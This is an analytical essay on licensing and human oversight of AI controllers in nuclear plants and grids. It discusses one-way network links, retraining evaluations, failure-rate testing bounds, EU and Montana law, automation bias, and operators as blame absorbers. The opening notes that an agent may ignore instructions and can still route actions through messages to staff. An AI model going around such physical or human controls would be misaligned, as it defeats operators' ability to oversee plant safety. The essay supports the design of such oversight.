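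A plant can remove the routes through which an agent could change its setpoints. Some industrial sites use one-way links, which let readings leave the control network but physically cannot carry anything back. An agent on the far side of such a link cannot change a setpoint, whatever tools it has. This is a much stronger safeguard than instructing the agent not to change setpoints, because a language model may not follow its instructions. A regulator should therefore classify an agent by what its connections and permissions allow, and disregard what its instructions forbid.

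Even with the one-way link, an agent has one route left: it can send messages to people, such as an email asking a technician to close a valve. Whether that message is advice or an order depends on how the company has told its staff to treat it.

### Retraining

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets a company make some changes to its plant without the agency's prior approval. It applies to modifications that affect a function in the plant's safety analysis or how that function is controlled. The company needs a licence amendment if the change would more than minimally raise the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, or if it could cause such equipment to malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated.

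If a trained controller moves the rods, retraining it changes how the plant controls the reactor's power, even if the company replaces no hardware. The company should therefore have to evaluate each new version. It could object that retraining only changes some numbers in a file and that the controller still has the same function, which is to hold the power at its target. But those numbers determine how the rods move, so a new version is more like a new controller than a cosmetic change to the old one.

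Lee and colleagues give an example of how much can change. Their original model always started with the two groups of rods in the same positions. They trained another version on the same number of examples, half with those starting positions and half with the positions swapped, and labeled each example with its starting positions. They then tested this version 2,000 times from the original starting positions.

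| Error in final power | Original model | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 per cent | 92.0 per cent of runs | 67.3 per cent of runs |
| Within 5 per cent | 97.4 per cent of runs | 99.6 per cent of runs |
| Within 10 per cent | 100 per cent of runs | 99.9 per cent of runs |

The new version is much less precise than the original, and it made errors of more than 10 per cent, which the original never did in its test. It was even less reliable from the swapped positions, where its largest error was 21.2 per cent. An engineer who looked only at the middle row would still approve it as an improvement. The researchers regard the loss of precision as a trade-off for handling two situations with one model, which is reasonable, but the plant's staff would still need to know about it.

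A company would struggle to show that retraining had not made a malfunction more likely. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. A company may make the judgement under section 50.59 without exact figures, but it needs some basis for it, which confinement can provide. If the limiter and the backup controller stay the same, and the company has already analysed the worst outcome they allow, retraining cannot produce a worse one. The company could then retrain the model fairly freely and save its full evaluations for changes to the limits.

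A learned controller can become less reliable when the plant changes, even if its software stays the same. A pump wears, a sensor ages, or new fuel behaves slightly differently, and the training data no longer describe the equipment. CNSC, ONR and NRC call this data drift and recommend continuous monitoring to detect it. Drift is hard to cover with a rule about modifications, because nobody has modified anything and so no event prompts an evaluation.

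Updates from a supplier are easier to handle, at least in principle. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, not at the rig, so a plant with a similar arrangement would depend on the supplier not to change the model. The plant could instead keep a fixed copy on its own computers and test each new version beside the old one before switching. That costs more, and the plant will often be using an older model than its competitors, but its engineers will know which version they approved.

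### Which model decided

In one test on a rig at Texas A&M, a user asked for 1.89 kilowatts of electricity, which the rig estimates from its heat. A neural network predicted that the rig would need 5.33 kilowatts of heating, with the rod at 65.91 per cent. The researchers passed these figures to GPT-4o as text, and it recommended moving the rod to around that position. If somebody had then moved the rod, it would be hard to say who had chosen the position, because the network calculated it, the language model recommended it, and the person would have carried out the recommendation.

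The correct heating power was 5.00 kilowatts. The network had also predicted that the rig would make only 1.10 kilowatts of electricity, 42 per cent less than the user wanted, which was a clear sign of trouble. But the researchers did not include that prediction in the message to GPT-4o, whose advice was reasonable given the incomplete information it had. A different output from either model, or a different choice by the person, would have put the rod somewhere else, so asking what would have happened otherwise doesn't identify a single decision-maker.

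A decision can be hard to trace even within one model. In the reactor simulations, Lee and colleagues balanced the training examples so that the second group of rods moved alone in 30 per cent of them. In the tests, the trained model moved that group alone 76 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the model was choosing the most reliable strategy and not just imitating its examples. In support, they report that the retrained version used the other group more often when they swapped the starting positions. The result could also have a simpler explanation, because a program that always picks its most probable answer will exaggerate small preferences in its training. Under either explanation, nobody at the company would have chosen to rely on the second group of rods.

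When several companies are involved, a failure may not trace back to any single decision. RAND, an American research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and gave AI to more and more of its operators. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options. Those without it struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves, and once a critical mass of operators had AI, the grid began to perform worse. RAND's account does not separate the AI's authority from that of the operator using it, or specify how many operators make up the critical mass. But licensing handles this kind of failure badly, because the grid could perform worse even if every operator held the right certificate and made a defensible choice.

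Engineers can make faults easier to trace by building a system from small modules with one defined job each, as CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend. The three agencies warn that the behaviour of one large model is difficult to explain or diagnose. If the company also records every message between the modules, an investigator can find the wrong number and trace it to its source. For the grid, RAND wants regulators to make power companies report any use of AI, which would at least let neighbouring operators know that AI was in use.

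But finding the faulty module doesn't establish who is responsible. The three regulators acknowledge that when a machine makes decisions, a human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, and that this could have profound effects on the licensing of reactor operators, but they go no further. The simplest solution is for the law to treat the whole chain as one piece of equipment and require a named person to authorise its use, rather than look for the model that made the decision. That person would know before any accident that they had to answer for the result, which record-keeping cannot achieve afterwards.

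### Three million trials

A company might hope to avoid these difficulties by testing its AI until nobody could doubt it. Suppose a controller fails with probability *p* each time it acts. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5 per cent:

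$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a perfect record of length *n* would occur less than one time in 20, so 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

The original model in the reactor simulations made no error of more than 10 per cent in 2,000 runs. The upper bound on the rate of such errors is therefore 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15 per cent, so they could still happen as often as once in every 670 commands. Showing that a controller meets Bye's standard of around one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, 1,500 times as many as in the simulations. The model made 53 errors of more than 5 per cent, or about one in every 38 runs.

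At one command a minute, it would take almost six years to test three million commands on a working plant. Even that would not be enough, because the formula needs independent trials and one minute of steady running is almost the same as the next. A simulator is much faster, but its trials have to represent the real plant. Suppose one command in 10,000 comes while a sensor is faulty, and the AI gets all of those commands wrong. Three million simulated trials with perfect sensors could show no failures, but the real failure rate would be at least one in 10,000, or 100 times the target.

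Testing has to start again whenever a model changes. In the reactor simulations, the retrained version made about two errors of more than 10 per cent in 2,000 runs, so the original's clean record would have been a poor guide to its accuracy. If a supplier retrained a model every week, the company would have to run about five trials a second, all week, to finish before the next version arrived.

CNSC, ONR and NRC go further and say that testing alone can't provide any significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. That is somewhat too strong, because 3/*n* is a valid upper bound on the failure rate of a fixed model under the conditions that the testers sampled. But the regulators are right about the harder problem, which is that testers can't sample conditions they haven't thought of.

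Adding a separate limiter reduces the reliability that the AI itself must demonstrate. If the limiter stops all but one in 1,000 of the AI's dangerous commands, the AI needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000 for the two together to reach one in a million. Demonstrating this rate takes 3,000 trials, which is practical even if the company has to repeat them after every update. The limiter is simple enough for engineers to analyse directly, and retraining the AI doesn't alter it. The calculation fails if the AI's mistakes tend to be the ones the limiter misses, so the testers should spend much of their effort looking for those.

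Experiments on real equipment have been far smaller than this. At Purdue's research reactor, AI only helped to tune the automation. The Texas A&M rig is physical equipment, but it uses an electric heater, so it cannot reproduce a chain reaction.

### The regulators' advice

The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators does not bind the others. Its main advice is that engineers should use the simplest technology that will do the job and should not rely on any single layer of protection alone for safety. Companies should start from existing nuclear standards, identify where the AI does not fit them, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk. The regulators did not expect nuclear standards specific to AI to be ready soon.

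The regulators also propose sorting AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. The most demanding category contains systems whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output people may not be able to check in time, such as AI-optimised control and protection software. These systems must either work properly or have a more robust backup that can cope when they fail. The regulators say some failures would be so serious that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. They are less concerned about a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box, where the small risk of damaging the box may be worth taking to spare workers the radiation.

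Under this scheme, an AI's category does not depend on how directly it controls the reactor. An AI that writes a power setpoint every few seconds belongs in the same category as one that moves the control rods, if the possible harm is the same. An AI that helps engineers design a protection system can be just as dangerous, but the engineers have months to check its work. The scheme is a better guide to risk than the definition of controls, but it has no legal force, and the regulators don't say which category would require a licensed operator.

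They have not published a joint answer since. A December 2024 briefing on the paper included a slide on proposals for further joint work (WINS, 2024). But the NRC's web page on its outside collaborations, updated in November 2026, lists no later paper by the three and describes a newer project with French and German organisations on using language software to analyse documents such as plant event reports. The agency's own AI strategy, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders), deals with how its staff will use the technology. The NRC also held a public workshop in September 2026 on regulatory and technical questions about the use of AI across the industry.

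The international work that comes closest to addressing AI in the control room is a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), the participants worked through a mock safety and security case for a hypothetical AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. Working through a specific case is sensible because the answers depend so much on what the AI is connected to. But an AI that monitors a plant has no authority to change anything, so the case does not cover the hardest part of the licensing question.

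## What a licensed human must be able to do, and whether people can do it

A rule that keeps a licensed human in charge of an AI could give that person any of four roles. The person can perform the act, for example by turning the switch that moves a control rod, consent to it beforehand, monitor the AI while it acts, with the power to stop it, or answer for the result afterwards. An operator who runs a plant by hand does all four, but when an AI is involved, the roles can easily be divided between it and several people. Suppose an AI changes a water temperature at three in the morning. The shift supervisor approved the change at ten the night before, an operator is watching the screens, and the company's paperwork lists the plant manager as responsible.

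A licensed human who performs the act needs skill at the controls. One who consents to it needs information in advance and real freedom to refuse. One who monitors it needs attention, enough time and a way to intervene. One who only answers for the result needs none of these, so that role is the easiest for a company to fill on paper.

US reactor rules allow only licensed people to fill the first role for controls, but accept consent or monitoring for other equipment. Laws written specifically about AI mostly require the third role or none.

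### What the laws on AI require

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), lists these systems. They include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems used to "directly protect" infrastructure, people or property. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

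In US reactor law, "directly" describes an effect on the reactor, but in the Act it describes protection. An AI that moves valves all day to save fuel directly affects a plant, but its purpose is not to protect anything. It could still qualify as a safety component, because the Act's definition also covers parts whose failure endangers people or property. But the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, interprets the Commission's draft guidelines narrowly, with several conditions that a system must meet together. A supplier would have an obvious reason to call its product an efficiency tool.

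Suppliers of systems in the category must make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It also requires the company to suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

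None of this requires a licence or an outside examination. The Act is stricter about some other uses of AI. Two competent people must normally each confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, whereas one overseer is enough for AI used in a town's water supply. Article 26 leaves other legal duties in place, so a country that licenses its reactor operators can keep doing so.

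These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under a grace period, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will matter a good deal for learned systems.

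Montana passed a law on AI-controlled infrastructure in April 2025. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required companies to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to test a plan for running the facility without the AI. Legislators removed both requirements. The law in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the company writes after deploying the system. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the act as requiring shutdowns, so the change is easy to miss.

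The final act applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it does not define the phrase. The version the Montana Legislature passed excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", and a company could try to describe frequent small valve adjustments that way. It also excludes software that makes recommendations in ordinary language, provided the software has a policy against generating unlawful content. A language model that advises grid operators could therefore fall outside the act.

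Most of the act restricts the state. Montana may limit the private use of computing only where doing so is demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest. A future state rule that required licensed people to supervise AI might have to pass that test. The original bill gave returning a facility to human control as an example of such an interest, while the final version gives developing a risk management policy. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so the state could still defend the rule, but the original wording would have made that easier.

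The most detailed advice comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of such equipment "without a human in the loop". They say that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions there, and that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't mention operators' licences as a condition for supervising AI.

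| | Role it gives a person | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor controls | Performing the act | A licence |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring, with power to override and stop | Competence, training and authority |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Taking over from the AI | Nothing specified |
| Montana's law as passed | None | Nothing |
| CISA's guidance (voluntary) | Consent or monitoring, depending on the system | Training |

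### The case for a licensed person

The argument for putting a licensed person over an AI depends on that person understanding the plant, noticing when the AI does something wrong, and having the time and means to intervene. It also depends on a regulator being able to hold them to account, which gives them a reason to take care.

The first four form a chain, because a failure at any step lets the AI's mistake through. Suppose an operator has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of stopping the mistake is

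$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If the operator notices only half of the AI's mistakes and succeeds at each of the other three steps 90 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all four steps falls to 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36 per cent. A licensing examination mainly measures the first step.

### Knowing a plant that somebody else runs

Operators learn how a plant works partly by running it. Bye asks whether their skills will degrade when the job becomes monitoring, and whether a generation of operators who have only monitored will be able to intervene. CISA also lists loss of manual skill among the risks of AI.

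In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without automation. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, even when they had rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is discouraging for the licensing argument, since a person supervising an AI mostly needs these cognitive skills.

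Newer evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. But any effect of the AI appeared after only a few months of use.

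Reactor operators, like airline pilots, already have to retrain and retest regularly, often on simulators. A company could add sessions in which the AI fails or gives plausible but wrong explanations. CISA suggests teaching staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. Operators who can hear that a pump is running badly have some protection against software that reports it is fine, but remote operators lack this check.

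Operators also need to understand the AI, but perhaps not its inner workings. Bye cites a distinction by the researchers Skraaning and Jamieson between seeing into automation and seeing through it. Seeing into an AI means understanding how it computes its answers, which Bye does not expect to be possible. Seeing through it means understanding its reasons for a particular conclusion. An operator can check a reason such as "the flow is falling while the pump speed is constant" against the instruments.

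### Noticing a mistake

People with a reliable machine to help them often stop looking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, students who relied on it responded to 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. The instruments showed both groups everything they needed.

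Professional qualifications and experience give only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly 20 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

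Evidence from nuclear control rooms is more mixed. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operators in a full nuclear simulator at different levels of automation. Laboratory research had suggested that people lose awareness of a system as machines take over more of the work. They did not find this trade-off, and questioned whether results from simple tasks apply to trained crews. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the theory, which is about how people cope once the automation fails. Both may be right, since crews can stay well informed during normal operation and still be unprepared for a failure.

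An older experiment at the Halden simulator in Norway shows how much operators depend on the display. In the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, researchers ran 14 crews of licensed operators through accidents at a simulated pressurised-water reactor. At one point a relief valve failed to close fully after the crew had used it to lower the pressure, and the crew had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. None of the seven crews whose display showed the first valve as closed shut the second in time, while all seven whose display showed it as open did. If the display had made no difference, a split this complete in this direction would occur by chance about once in 3,400 experiments.

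All 14 crews were trained and attentive, and they knew they were in an experiment, yet their licences didn't help them see a fact that the display had hidden. The experiment didn't involve AI, but the result applies to any AI between the sensors and the screen.

If better AI makes mistakes much less often, operators will probably catch a smaller share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage for tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did. The total number of AI mistakes that operators miss may still fall, because there would be far fewer to catch.

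False alarms can also wear operators down. CISA wants companies to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real faults. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000 and the AI gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other hours, operators will get about ten false alarms for each real one. They learn to dismiss alarms as a result, and may dismiss the real one too.

### Enough time and a working switch

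The same Halden experiment measured how long trained crews need to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. In the simple version, 13 of the 14 crews finished within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a broken steam pipe hid some of the usual signs, and only seven crews finished within the 25 minutes allowed. The physical task was much the same, so the delay came mostly from working out what had happened.

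An AI that acts quickly can leave people far less time than that. CISA warns that with AI in active control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. It suggests safety thresholds or pauses at which a human must step in. These help only if the plant can safely wait while operators diagnose the problem. Sixty seconds is plenty of time to reject an obviously absurd setpoint, but not to work through the kind of problem that half the crews at Halden failed to solve.

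Sometimes an operator can act correctly before understanding the problem. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its data units began sending false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. The flight computers responded as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, and the aircraft recovered after losing 650 feet. It pitched down again less than three minutes later. The pilots recovered a second time and landed safely at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

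In this case a machine acted wrongly and a qualified human corrected it, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The dive was obvious to everyone on board, whereas a reactor operator gets no such warning when power meters drift by 2 per cent. The captain also had his controls in front of him already, and the right response was the same whatever the cause. Even so, at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, mostly because the first dive threw them against the ceiling before anyone could have prevented it.

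An intervention also needs equipment that works. Bye cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 as an example of designers trusting technology and failing to account for people. In the second accident, the pilots had the authority to override the system, and they cut the power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, as the procedure instructed. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand, so they lacked the physical means to recover.

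The "stop" button in Article 14 has to halt the AI in a safe state, but some infrastructure isn't safe when it is simply switched off. A small passively cooled reactor may be able to shut down and wait. A grid still has to match supply and demand every second after its AI stops, so a person or another system must take over immediately. Montana's original bill directed companies to consider the disruption that a shutdown could cause. CISA recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. A company that chooses manual control has to employ enough people who can still do it.

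### When the human is wrong

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace it, which was the right response, but within a few minutes the licensed operators cut the flow back sharply. One instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, and their training had taught them to fear overfilling it. A light on the panel seemed to show that the relief valve was closed, but it only showed that the signal to close had been sent. More than two hours passed before somebody stopped the leak by shutting a second valve, and about half the core melted.

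The operators had licences, authority and working controls, and they had time. They did not understand what was happening, so their ability to override the automatic system made the accident much worse. (The misleading light closely resembles the one that defeated seven crews at Halden, nearly 30 years later.)

Whether an override improves safety depends on how often people use it wrongly. Suppose an AI makes a wrong decision with probability *p*. The operator catches a share *c* of the wrong decisions, and mistakenly overrides a share *m* of the right ones. The chance of a wrong outcome is then

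$$p\,(1-c) + (1-p)\,m$$

An operator might catch 60 per cent of the AI's mistakes and wrongly override one correct decision in 1,000. If the AI is wrong once in 100 decisions, this operator roughly halves the rate of wrong outcomes, from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the same operator raises the rate about tenfold, from 0.01 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

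The formula doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Needlessly shutting down a reactor usually only costs the company money, but needlessly turning off the emergency cooling can destroy the plant. This is a good reason to give the person supervising an AI unrestricted power to stop it, but more limited power to do something else instead.

Experiments on people working with AI are consistent with the formula. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the AI tended to help when the humans were better than the AI, but adding the humans tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.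 The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they had to create something.

Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, and later trials gave mixed results. In a trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. The doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, in 2025, the researchers asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients. The doctors with GPT-4 clearly outscored those without it and did about as well as the model alone. The two trials show that whether a human adds anything depends on the task, but they don't measure what AI can do now, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

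These studies don't show that control rooms should remove their operators, because they measure average performance, often on tasks such as classifying images or judging written cases. A licensed operator is there mainly for the rare event that could cause a disaster. An operator who makes the average decision slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop the AI from doing something catastrophic once in 20 years, but an experiment with a few dozen doctors can't test whether they would.

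### Who takes the blame

The fifth premise is about accountability. A licence helps before any accident happens, because an operator who could lose it has a reason to refuse an order to run an AI with a broken display. An unlicensed employee has less to lose by complying and less standing to object.

A company can also use a licensed person mainly as somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can end up absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island accident. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the control panel had shown them misleading information and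 their training had not prepared them for this accident.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how unevenly blame can fall. An experimental Uber car, driving itself, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking during the tests. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, so this wasn't purely scapegoating, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and inattention was predictable.

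A GLRO who oversees 20 distant reactors could be in a similar position. If the AI makes a mistake that nobody could have caught in time, punishing the GLRO doesn't improve safety. It may even do harm, because the company can replace the GLRO and leave the system unchanged.

One reply is to give operators a more active role, such as running the plant by hand for part of each week or committing to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Bye offers what he calls a "wild idea", an adviser that randomly mixes good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners see. A plant could do this safely if ordinary software blocked the deliberately bad recommendations from reaching the equipment.

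Planted mistakes would also measure how well the supervision works. If an operator catches 45 out of 50, the best estimate of the catch rate is 90 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent. This would give a regulator some evidence of whether the operator notices mistakes, which a licensing examination barely tests. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the ones the AI really makes, and nobody can be sure in advance that they do.

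A regulator could also limit how many units one person supervises. If each of *N* units needs attention *r* times an hour, for *t* hours each time, the share of the operator's time that this takes is

$$u = N\,r\,t$$

Suppose each reactor needs 15 minutes of attention every ten hours. With 20 reactors, the operator is busy 20 × 0.1 × 0.25, or half the time, so about half of all new problems arise while the operator is dealing with another. With 40 reactors, the operator has no spare time and the queue grows. Limiting the number of reactors per operator based on this calculation is reasonable for unrelated problems. The limit fails when a shared fault affects every reactor at once, so regulators should also require that reactors can stay safe without an operator while they wait.

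Active roles and sensible limits make the licensed person's control more real. Where neither is practical, it is better to put the duty on the company. The EU takes a similar approach. Articles 14 and 26 bind suppliers and the companies that use their systems, and the overseer is someone they must equip and support. The ban on unlicensed manipulation of reactor controls also binds the company. A company can change the software, hire more staff or shut the system down, but a lone operator on a night shift usually can't do the first two.

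Company liability also has a weakness, because shareholders may pay a large fine years after the managers who chose the AI have left. A regulator could partly address this by requiring a named executive to approve what the AI is allowed to do and how many people supervise it. That executive would answer for decisions they had made themselves and had weeks to consider. The operator would answer only for what they could have seen and stopped during the shift.
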